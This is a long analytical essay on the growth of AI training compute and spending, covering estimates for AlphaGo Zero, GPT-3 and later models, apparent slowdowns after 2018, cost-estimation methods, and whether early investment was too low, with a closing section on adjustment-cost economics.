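On the first reading, the step is a sign of earlier neglect. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and could have afforded much larger runs well before AlphaGo. If a company could exceed the trend 100-fold as soon as it chose to, the trend did not reflect what companies could afford. Epoch AI tentatively suggests something similar: between 2010 and 2018 the field was in a "compute overhang", with experiments that were small relative to the available computing power. In its account, developers then realized that deep learning worked well at larger scales and expanded quickly, until runs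 beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI offers this to explain why growth later slowed, but says it isn't confident in the explanation.

The second reading is that larger runs became worth the cost only shortly before companies paid for them. According to OpenAI's history, several of the methods for using many chips at once arrived only in 2016 and 2017. Self-play offered a new use for computing power, because a program that generates its own games cannot run out of training examples. Go also promised a famous milestone, and Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the media attention might have justified the cost of DeepMind's game-playing systems.

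Epoch AI's overhang explanation is compatible with both readings. An overhang depends on what people could have built with the computing power they could afford, while underinvestment, as used here, depends on what they had reason to expect. In Epoch AI's account, growth sped up because developers learned that larger networks gave good results. Before then, there could have been an overhang even if everyone was spending a sensible amount.

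The training compute of regular-scale models doubled about every 5.9 months after 2016, close to the 5.3 months for all models before then. If a discovery had made compute more valuable to the whole field, we might expect growth in these models to have sped up too. Instead, the change seems confined to a few rich companies. But this evidence is hard to interpret, because many of the other projects came from universities, which could not have multiplied their budgets by a hundred however good the reason.

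Other companies could have done so, but for a long time they did not. In Epoch AI's data, the next runs above 10²³ FLOP after AlphaGo Zero were AlphaStar in October 2019 and the chatbot Meena in January 2020, both also from Google's laboratories. The first from outside Google was GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. Perhaps Google's competitors reasonably concluded that they had no use for a very expensive Go program. Or perhaps they were slow to see that the same amount of compute could produce something much more useful. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing what researchers at those companies were asking for in 2016 and 2017, and why they didn't get it.

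## Did growth slow after 2018, and were language models left behind?

In 2018, OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend was about to end. But by early 2021, it looked as though growth in the largest training runs had stopped almost immediately after OpenAI published its chart. If companies had been scaling up as fast as was sensible, it is unclear why they paused, or why language models, which later attracted most of the money, had received so little compute until then.

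### An apparent stall after AlphaGo Zero

In early 2021, Alex Lyzhov added the largest recent training runs to OpenAI's chart. The record for training compute had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest of the new runs, used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3's.

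This result relied on estimates that outsiders had to piece together. An earlier calculation put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. It assumed that each of 600 versions of the program used its own 16 TPUs for two weeks. DeepMind's later paper described twelve agents, each using 32 TPUs for 44 days. Epoch AI now lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/22 of the earlier estimate.

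Lohn and Musser (2022) found a much smaller shortfall in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University policy paper that shares its title with OpenAI's post. On their trend line, the largest training run should have reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days by the day OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 3,640, so it fell short by a factor of 5.5. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months instead implies that GPT-3 should have used about 300 times as much compute as it did. The two estimates differ so much because AlphaGo Zero itself used roughly 50 times the compute on Lohn and Musser's line, which means that much of the apparent stall was other projects catching up with that one program.

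Lohn and Musser thought a slowdown might already have begun, and that cost, chip supply and engineering would soon force one if it hadn't. If computing prices stayed flat, by June 2026 a single run on the trend line would cost more than the United States produces in a year. Halving prices every two years would delay this by only eleven months. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, and that by December 2025 one run would need every data-center chip for three years. The engineering problem was that the largest models no longer fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, needed 280 GPUs. At large enough scales, the chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from one another.

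The cost and supply arguments are good reasons not to extend the trend through the 2020s, but they don't explain a slowdown in 2018, because the training runs of 2018 to 2020 were much too small to reach either limit. Lohn and Musser themselves estimate that a model with 100 trillion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-3, would need only 0.2% of one year's supply of chips. Engineering is a more plausible explanation, since they say the machine that trained GPT-3 was effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world.

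In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) tested for a slowdown using the models in Epoch AI's data that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. Lohn compared a straight line on the logarithmic scale with a line that bends once. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Lohn used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra adjustable numbers. The bent line scored 32 points better, and a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence.

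Lohn thinks diminishing returns are the likely cause. Going by OpenAI's results on programming problems, raising a model's training budget from $10 million to $100 million increases its success rate from about 64% to 74%. But OpenAI published those results in 2023, so they can't have influenced anyone in 2018. Lohn also points out that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models grew longer, from about 250 days between GPT-1 and GPT-2 to 500 between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is weak evidence of slower growth, because GPT-3 took about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2.

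### Epoch AI's estimate of the slowdown

Epoch AI also found a slowdown in its 2024 report, which tracks the ten largest models at any time. Training compute for these models grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020 (90% interval 5.9 to 8.0), doubling every 4.3 months. In Epoch's preferred fit, growth slowed at the start of 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9), or a doubling every 5.8 months. The earlier figure includes more than two years of this slower growth, so growth before 2018 was probably faster than 6.9-fold. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with a range from October 2016 to August 2019.

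As mentioned earlier, the preferred fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the later growth rate. Epoch AI also tried lines that could jump to a new level as well as change slope:

| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Type of break | Best date | Growth per year afterward (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Change of slope | January 2018 | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Included | Change of slope | January 2018 | 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) |
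| Left out | Jump and change of slope | August 2018 | 4.8-fold (3.8 to 6.0) |
| Included | Jump and change of slope | June 2018 | 4.4-fold (3.7 to 5.3) |

Growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply compute by about 18 between January 2018 and GPT-3's release 29 months later, while growth of 4.8-fold a year would multiply it by about 44.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, and a line with a break did better than a straight line every time. But the break improved predictions only slightly. When Epoch AI fitted each line to 90% of the data and used it to predict the rest, leaving out the AlphaGo models, the average squared error was 0.53 for the straight line and 0.51 for the line with a break.

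The slowdown seems to have affected only the largest runs. Training compute for notable models, which Epoch AI selects for importance rather than compute, grew 3.2-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020 and 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. After 2018, growth at the frontier slowed to about the pace of the rest of the field.

### What the newer AlphaGo figures change

The current database gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which probably leaves out self-play, though no entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains the new figure. The lower figure makes AlphaGo Zero only the fifth-largest run up to that time and greatly changes Lyzhov's comparison.

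By the new figures, the largest training run before May 2015 was for the language model SNM-skip, at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In May 2018, the month of OpenAI's post, the largest to date was for Facebook's image classifier ResNeXt-101, at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. In May 2021, the record was still GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Estimates used | Doublings in the three years before May 2018 | Doublings in the three years after |
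|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov | about 10 | less than 1 |
| Epoch AI's current database | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| The same, without SNM-skip | 7.3 | 5.2 |

The stall disappears, and whether any slowdown remains depends on one language model from 2014. Growth was also very uneven. Record training compute rose by only a third between September 2016 and August 2019, then 36-fold by May 2020. Part of that plateau may be an error, because Google's translation system held the record in 2016 and nobody knows its training compute to within a factor of three.

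The older figures, which include self-play, are still the better guide to investment. By those figures, DeepMind's AlphaGo project carried out two exceptionally large training runs in 2017, and nobody far exceeded them for more than three years. But one project this unusual is a poor baseline for judging whether companies in general lost interest afterward.

Epoch AI does not appear to have replaced the estimate of 6.9-fold growth before mid-2020. The training-compute trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, starts in 2020 and gives growth of about 5-fold a year for frontier language models (90% interval 4 to 6). For notable models since 2010, the latest analysis gives 4.7-fold (4.3 to 5.2), although the headline above it gives 4.4.

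Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model has also changed. In April 2026 it still included models that were among the ten largest at release, but by October it included only those in the top five. This should hardly affect the long-run rate, because in the 2024 report, growth from 2010 to May 2024 was 5.3-fold a year under either definition.

### Was computing power going unused before 2018?

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because the compute overhang described earlier ran out when the largest runs reached about 10²² FLOP and began to need dedicated clusters.

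Individual training runs give this some support. During the plateau from 2016 to 2019, the largest runs used between 6.6 × 10²¹ and 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the proposed limit. Facebook's language model RoBERTa also came close, with 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in July 2019. Nvidia's Megatron models then passed 10²² FLOP in September. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes growth in frontier compute since 2018 mainly to larger training clusters.

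Other details fit this explanation less well. If runs beyond 10²² FLOP were much harder to arrange, we would expect slow growth after developers reached that level. But GPT-3 used about 28 times as much compute as the first Megatron run to pass it, and came only eight months later. And if self-play counts, AlphaGo Zero had already used 16 times 10²² FLOP in 2017. This doesn't refute the explanation, because self-play is easier to spread over many machines than the training of one large network, but Google evidently had plenty of chips.

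If Epoch AI is right, the rapid growth before 2018 is partly evidence of earlier underuse. Developers could multiply their compute every few months because they had been using so little of what was available to them, and growth slowed when they had to start building dedicated clusters. The growth rate would then reflect the low starting point more than whether spending was adequate. It would not show whether anyone should have known to use more compute earlier. Epoch AI is not confident in its explanation, so this argument deserves little weight.

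### How far behind language models were

A chart of the largest training runs shows only the method that received the most compute at each moment. According to Lohn and Musser, that was image recognition in the early 2010s, then games, then language. Another method could receive almost no compute for years without changing the trend line.

The Transformer is the obvious example. The run in the 2017 paper that introduced it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate. Epoch AI reached a similar figure by counting operations. The network processed batches of 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for 300,000 steps, at about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token for the forward pass and three times that with the backward pass:

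25,000 × 300,000 × 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is 0.081 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which another Google-owned laboratory published four months later, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 21,000 times OpenAI's figure for the Transformer. Without the compute used for self-play, the ratio is still about 90.

Language models then closed the gap very quickly. The table uses Epoch AI's current estimates for the language models and the older figure of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero:

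| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | AlphaGo Zero's compute as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 22,000 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8,900 |
| BERT-Large (Google) | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 570 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 85 |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 4.9 |
| Meena | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
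| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.5 |

Compute grew about 17,000-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, doubling every 1.7 months. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimates that compute for all notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year (7.4 to 12.2) from June 2017 to May 2024. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, when they had caught up with the overall frontier. Epoch AI interprets this as language models starting from a low base and climbing quickly once they became popular.

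OpenAI's projects show the same shift. Epoch AI estimates that the program OpenAI trained in 2017 to play one-on-one Dota 2 took 33 times as much compute as GPT-1 the following year, and that OpenAI Five took 35 times as much as GPT-2. OpenAI could clearly have trained larger language models at the time, but it was using most of its compute for games.

Language as a whole was not neglected, however. SNM-skip and Google's translation system were both language models, and by current figures each held the overall record for training compute when it appeared. The translation system took about 900 times as much compute as the Transformer, which Google published nine months later. Google was willing to pay for large runs where it had a product that needed them, but hardly anyone had tried training a very large Transformer on general text.

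So rapid growth in the largest training runs can hide the neglect of one method. GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so judging by compute alone, Google could have trained a language model of nearly that size more than two years earlier. It would have been harder than that comparison suggests, because the chips training a large language model have to exchange results constantly.

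Defenders of the investors can reply that nobody yet knew which method would be worth scaling up. The Transformer began as a method for translation, and GPT-1 did not appear until a year later. In May 2018, OpenAI listed the Transformer among six noteworthy results that had used little compute, including generative adversarial networks and the word-representation method Word2Vec, but did not single it out as the one to scale up. A company that had spent AlphaGo Zero's budget on each of the six would have wasted most of the money.

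But this kind of uncertainty is a reason to try several methods at moderate scale. Repeating all six results with a hundred times the compute would have taken at most about 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.6% of what AlphaGo Zero used. The researchers' time would probably have cost more than the chips.

Developers tested the Transformer at larger scales fairly soon. Google trained BERT-Large with 38 times the original model's compute 16 months after the Transformer paper, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 260 times the original model's compute after 20 months. OpenAI took another 15 months to get to GPT-3.

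## How much money did the growth represent?

Spending on the compute for a typical well-known training run roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022, and spending on the largest runs grew faster still until 2017. But the sums were small. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost range from about $1 million to $62 million, and even the highest is about 0.4% of what Google spent on research and development in 2017.

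### How much of the growth was extra spending

As in OpenAI's estimates from GPU time, training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, the running time and the utilization (the fraction of the rated speed that chips achieve in practice). Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three have grown since 2018, using models that were among the ten largest at release:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
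|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth factors, because the factors multiply. Epoch AI left out utilization, which it could estimate for only 22 models and which rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

Developers pay for chip-hours, so using more chips or running them longer costs more money. Chip-hours per training run grew about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). Faster chips add compute at no extra cost only if their price is no higher than that of the chips they replace. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists a price of $5,000 for Nvidia's K80 in 2014 and $15,000 for its A100 in 2020. The rated speed rose from 8 trillion to 312 trillion operations a second, partly because the newer chip works with less precise numbers. Although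 the price tripled, a dollar bought about 13 times as much speed.

For the years before 2018, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a simpler split, into spending and price-performance (how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys). On a logarithmic scale, growth in spending is growth in compute minus growth in price-performance:

0.7 − 0.12 ≈ 0.58 orders of magnitude a year

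Price-performance improved by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, which means it doubled about every two and a half years. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each of 124 systems and fitted a line, which gave a slightly lower figure for growth in cost, 0.51 orders of magnitude a year. Combining this with a second estimate, based on the prices of the actual chips used, gave 0.49 (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56), or about threefold a year.

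The same method works for OpenAI's chart. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest run grew 344,000-fold, while price-performance improved only about 4.2-fold. Spending on the largest run must therefore have grown about 82,000-fold in 61 months, or roughly ninefold a year. The earlier figure of eightfold was lower because it assumed that hardware price-performance improved at the faster rate of Moore's law.

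### Starting from two cents

On Epoch AI's trend line, the compute for a typical notable system cost about $0.02 in June 2009 and $80,000 in July 2022. These figures cover only the final training run's share of the hardware cost, assuming that chips reach 35% of their rated speed and that developers replace them after two years.

Two cents is the wear on a graphics card during a short run, and nobody needed permission to spend it. The typical cost was still very low in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, about 5,000 times the trend, so a typical notable system cost about $300. Cottier and colleagues assume that an AI researcher or engineer costs a company about $330,000 a year, or more than $1,000 per working day. That figure is from a later period, but even at half that rate, the final run of a typical notable system in 2017 cost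 less than employing one researcher for a day.

Most of the growth in this series thus happened at costs that would have been negligible in a research budget. The 15,000-fold increase from two cents to $300 is little evidence of what investors thought of AI, because researchers could achieve much of it by running their existing hardware for longer.

The largest runs are better evidence, but they also started very low. At the prices behind the $1.5 million estimate, a dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2017 and about a quarter as much in 2012. AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would then have cost about $10. (Its creators also had to own the two graphics cards, but they could keep using them afterward.)

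After 2015, spending on the largest runs grew more slowly. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models that were among the ten largest at release and found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Without the models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost is harder to estimate, costs grew about threefold a year.

The 2023 analysis found that the training cost of 25 large-scale systems grew only about 1.6-fold a year, from $30,000 in October 2015 to $1 million in June 2022. The rate is low partly because the series begins just after the jump of late 2015 and includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were expensive for their time.

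AlphaGo Zero held the record for training cost longer than it held the record for compute. By the same method, GPT-3 cost only $0.7 million, because hardware had become cheaper. The first model to cost more than AlphaGo Zero was Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, about four years later. The $1.5 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero implies about twice as much compute as OpenAI's figure, and with OpenAI's figure it would have cost about the same as GPT-3. Either way, the highest known spending on a single training run hardly rose between late 2017 and mid-2020.

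### Why the estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ so much

Three common measures of a training run's cost are the price of buying the hardware, the price of renting it, and the value it lost during the run, called the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, so a $10,000 chip used for one month adds about $270 to the amortized cost. They estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the amortized cost of the final training run, including electricity, was $40 million.

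The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) calculated the rental price. DeepMind had reported a three-day run in which the program played 4.9 million games against itself and took about 0.4 seconds over each move. At about 211 moves a game, this would require 1,595 machines with four TPUs each. Google rented out TPUs for $6.50 an hour at the time:

1,595 × 4 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 ≈ $3.0 million

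DeepMind also reported a 40-day run with 29 million games. Its network had twice as many layers, so each move probably took about twice as long. That brings the rental price to $35.4 million.

Carey guessed that computing cost Google about a tenth of what it charged the public, which gives about $3 million for the longer run. A figure of $3 million can therefore mean either the short run at public prices or the longer run at Google's internal cost. Including earlier experiments, Carey estimated that the project cost Google $3 million to $10 million at its internal cost.

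Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the hardware used to train the system had cost as much as $35 million to buy, according to a 2017 article in Wired. This is almost the same as the rental estimate, apparently by coincidence. Other DeepMind projects also used the hardware, so only part of the cost should be attributed to AlphaGo Zero. Allowing for this and for electricity, Carey estimated $10 million to $30 million and settled on $10 million as a rough figure for the whole project. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of $1.5 million is probably too low and suggests about $17 million.

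These estimates are easier to reconcile if we price the same chips in all three ways. The rental calculation for the 40-day run implies about 5,700 TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a first-generation TPU cost Google about $11,000, including its share of the servers and network, so buying all of them would have cost about $62 million. The chips would have lost about half their value by mid-2017, and 40 days of training would have used up about 3.5% of the rest, or $1.1 million. The same run therefore costs $62 million if we count the purchase price of the chips, $35 million if we count rent, or $1.1 million if we count only the value used up during training.

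The purchase price matters most to a newcomer, who has to raise the money before training anything. Google could use the chips for something else after a training run, so the amortized cost is closer to what it had to consider when deciding whether to train a model. But Cottier and colleagues' method for estimating amortized cost may give figures that are too low. It gives only $0.7 million for the final run of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, while Meta reported spending about $2 million.

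Estimates for GPT-3 vary less. Epoch AI estimates $0.7 million using the average price trend for GPUs, or $1.1 million using the price of the chips OpenAI used. An often-quoted estimate of $4.6 million assumes that OpenAI rented GPUs at $1.50 an hour and ran them at 25% of their rated speed, while Epoch AI assumes $0.52 an hour and 35%. Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* gives $4.3 million, also based on rental prices.

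| Basis of the estimate | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware | $1.1 million to $1.5 million | $0.7 million to $1.1 million |
| Carey's guess at Google's internal cost | $3 million | |
| Rental | $35 million | $4.3 million to $4.6 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $35 million to $62 million | |

All of these figures are for the final run except the purchase prices, which are for hardware that other projects could also use.

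### How much companies could have spent

Carey compared these costs with the 2017 research and development budgets of the two companies that spent the most, Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion). A $10 million project was 0.06% of Google's budget, or about five hours of spending. Even $62 million was less than two days' worth, so the choice between estimates for AlphaGo Zero makes little difference to this comparison.

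The comparison has limits, because a research budget mostly pays for people and projects that a company already wants, and managers can't redirect all of it. It shows that Google could have afforded a much larger run, but not that the run would have been worth the money. (The researcher Andy Jones later made a similar argument about what large companies could have spent on language models in 2020.)

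Carey's main question was how long the trend could last before it became unaffordable. With compute doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Hardware prices fall tenfold in 4 to 12 years, which slows the growth in cost a little, and Carey calculated that the cost would rise tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years. The essay took $20 billion, roughly the whole research budget of Google or Amazon, as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 orders of magnitude:

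3.3 × 1.13 ≈ 3.7 years

3.3 × 1.39 ≈ 4.6 years

The formula in Carey's notes mistakenly treats 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude per year, when it is the number of years per order of magnitude. Correcting this gives 3.5 to 4.2 years, so the conclusion hardly changes. By Carey's own figures, a company would have had to spend $20 billion on one run between early 2022 and early 2023. If the US government had been willing to spend 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, the trend could have lasted five or six years.

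OpenAI was more optimistic. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a congressional committee shortly before the essay appeared that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing kinds of hardware. Carey called this "a bold prediction", and it was wrong. Five more years at that pace, even starting from AlphaGo Zero, would have produced a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 65 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which came out in 2025.

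By early 2023, nobody had come close to spending Carey's ceiling of $20 billion on a training run. Training GPT-4, released that March, cost about $40 million by the amortized method and $78 million at rental prices, so the ceiling was 250 to 500 times higher. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the most expensive known run. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

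Carey presented the ceiling as an upper limit and said that the trend might end sooner. If growth slowed around 2018, as Epoch AI's 2024 analysis suggests, it slowed well before that limit. The largest known training project at the time cost, by Carey's estimate, less than a thousandth of Google's research budget, so a shortage of money at the largest companies can't explain the slowdown. Either engineering problems made larger runs impractical, or the companies didn't expect larger runs to be worth the cost.

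### What the largest run leaves out

Training compute excludes experiments, salaries and inference, which together can cost more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone used 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14% as much as the final model. About 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, went into smaller models.

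Staff are the other large expense. In four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined closely, pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of development costs. GPT-3's amortized hardware cost was about $4 million, including experiments. If hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, as it did across the four projects, developing GPT-3 cost about $6 million to $9 million. That is several times the lower estimates for its final run, but still tiny compared with a large technology company's research budget.

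Final training runs are an even smaller share of a company's total computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference, so the final runs of its released models took about 7% of its computing budget. These shares come from a period when AI companies had products to sell, so they may not apply to 2017.

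The largest run can also grow when total spending doesn't. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on computing and divides it among 100 runs of $100,000 each. The next year it does ten runs of $1 million, and the year after that it spends the full $10 million on one run. The largest run has grown a hundredfold in two years, but the budget hasn't changed. On OpenAI's chart, this laboratory would appear to be investing more in AI each year.

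Some of the growth in compute probably happened this way. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and a company can train one model for longer on the same machines by training fewer models. But concentration can't be the main explanation after 2015, because companies were also buying much more hardware for each run. The cost of acquiring that hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, according to Cottier and colleagues.

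For the years before 2018, it is harder to dismiss the possibility that labs moved existing hardware to larger training runs without a proportional rise in total spending. DeepMind also used AlphaGo Zero's hardware for other projects, so putting thousands of chips on one program for 40 days was partly a decision about priorities. That decision is some evidence of how much Google valued the project, since other teams could have used the chips, but it doesn't show that Google's total spending on AI rose in proportion.

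The chart also doesn't show how many companies were spending. It would look the same whether one company or fifty had trained a $10 million model in 2017. Judging whether AI as a whole received too little money would require counting the other projects, and most of the well-known ones cost hundreds of dollars each.

### Spending since 2020

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown faster than cost mostly because hardware has improved, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023.

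If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from 2020 to 2026, they would rise more than a thousandfold. Even using the lower estimates of GPT-3's cost, a leading run in 2026 would then cost around a billion dollars or more, which is higher than the record on Poleg's chart. The cost estimates for individual models may miss some of the most expensive runs, because companies now publish less about how they train their models.

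Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Both companies are now spending at a yearly rate well above the $20 billion that Carey thought a private company might be able to spend on one experiment, though their totals cover more than a single run.

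Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the AI capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the total capital spending of five of them, including Google's parent company Alphabet, would exceed the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter. In 2017, the most expensive known training project cost Google about as much as it spent on research every five hours. The growth before 2020 started from such a small base that it could continue for years before large companies had to consider whether they could afford it.

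Companies that waited for better chips could buy the same compute for much less, so it doesn't follow that they should have spent this much earlier. At Epoch AI's estimated 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, Grok 4's training compute would have cost about $2.5 billion in 2017, or 15% of Google's research budget. At the rental price used for AlphaGo Zero, it would have cost about $110 billion.

Later investors also knew much more. They had seen what GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do, and by 2024 OpenAI had annual revenue of about $3.7 billion. A company in 2017 would have had to guess both that language models would improve with scale and that people would pay for them. The spending of 2026 may also turn out to be too high, which would make it a poor standard for judging earlier investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest AI developers are planning infrastructure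 that costs far more than their current profits can cover.

A better test is what companies could have tried cheaply at the time. Training the original Transformer cost about $930 at rental prices, according to Voronoi. At the same price per operation, a run the size of GPT-2's would have cost about $240,000 in 2017. Google could easily have afforded that, even if the first several attempts had failed. Neither hardware prices nor the lack of customers was a good reason not to try. The only remaining reason is the uncertainty, discussed earlier, about which method was worth scaling up.

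## Can spending that grows this fast still be too low?

Spending can triple every year and still stay far below the level its expected returns would justify, because you can't tell from a growth rate how large the shortfall was at the start. With plausible numbers, a large shortfall can last for well over a decade. But economists have good explanations for why a well-run company might spend very little at first and expand over several years, so low initial spending isn't necessarily a mistake.

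### How long a large gap lasts

Let the gap be the warranted level of spending divided by actual spending. A gap of 1 means that spending is right, and a gap of 1,000 means that it is a thousand times too low. If the warranted level multiplies by *w* each year and actual spending by *s*, then after *t* years

gap = starting gap × (*w*/*s*)^*t*

The gap shrinks only if *s* is larger than *w*, and it closes after

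*t* = log(starting gap) / log(*s*/*w*)

Spending on a typical well-known training run roughly tripled each year. At that rate, spending that starts at a thousandth of the warranted level would reach it in 6.3 years if the warranted level stayed constant. If the warranted level doubled every year, the gap would shrink by a factor of only 1.5 a year and take 17 years to close. If the warranted level also tripled every year, spending would remain a thousandth of it.

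| Years | Actual spending | Gap if the warranted level stays at $1 million | Warranted level if it doubles yearly | Gap in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 | $27,000 | 37 | $8 million | 296 |
| 6 | $729,000 | 1.4 | $64 million | 88 |
| 10 | $59 million | closed | $1.0 billion | 17 |
| 17 | $129 billion | closed | $131 billion | 1.0 |

The shortfall in dollars grows for most of this time. If the warranted level doubles every year, the shortfall rises from just under $1 million to about $965 million after ten years, even though the ratio of warranted to actual spending falls from 1,000 to 17. The shortfall starts to shrink only about a year before actual spending catches up.

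Spending on the largest runs grew about ninefold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, spending a thousand times below the warranted level would catch up in about three years if that level stayed constant, or in under five if it doubled yearly. The largest projects could therefore have been much too small in 2012 and about the right size by 2017, while typical projects remained much too small.

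Growth in spending equals growth in the warranted level multiplied by the factor by which the gap shrinks. If investors spent the right amount throughout, the warranted level for the largest run must have risen about 82,000-fold in 61 months. If it rose just under 300-fold, the gap must have shrunk by about the same factor. The growth is therefore a reason to suspect either that spending was far too low in 2012 or that the value of a large run changed enormously in five years.

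### Adjustment costs can make a gradual climb the best policy

A company that buys a thousand chips can't put them all to good use the next day. The textbook chapter *Fixed Capital Investment and Tobin's Q* (2017) lists the costs of planning, installing equipment, reorganizing the plant and retraining workers. Economists call these adjustment costs, and they usually assume that each extra machine installed in a year costs more to absorb than the one before. That makes it cheaper to spread an expansion over several years.

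The theory takes its name from *q*, the economist James Tobin's ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its capital. A firm should keep adding capital until the full cost of the next unit, including the cost of absorbing it, equals marginal *q*, the value of that unit once installed. Nobody can observe marginal *q* directly, but Abel and Eberly (1993), in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, credit Fumio Hayashi with showing in 1982 when it equals Tobin's ratio, which can be observed. Roughly, the firm must sell in a competitive market, and its output and adjustment costs must grow in proportion to its size. Google didn't fit these conditions, and its share price mostly reflected advertising, so we can't use *q* to check whether DeepMind had too few chips.

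The theory can still explain why the best policy might look like the growth in training compute. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and is worth $30,000 once it is working. A laboratory that has *K* machines and adds *I* more in a year also pays adjustment costs of $5,000 × *I*²/*K*. Absorbing one more machine then costs $10,000 × *I*/*K*, and the laboratory should expand until

10,000 + 10,000 × *I*/*K* = 30,000

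This gives *I*/*K* = 2. Each year, the laboratory should add two machines for each one it has, which triples the total. If it starts with ten machines, it has 7,290 after six years. Throughout those years, a working machine is worth three times its price, but buying more machines sooner would lose money.

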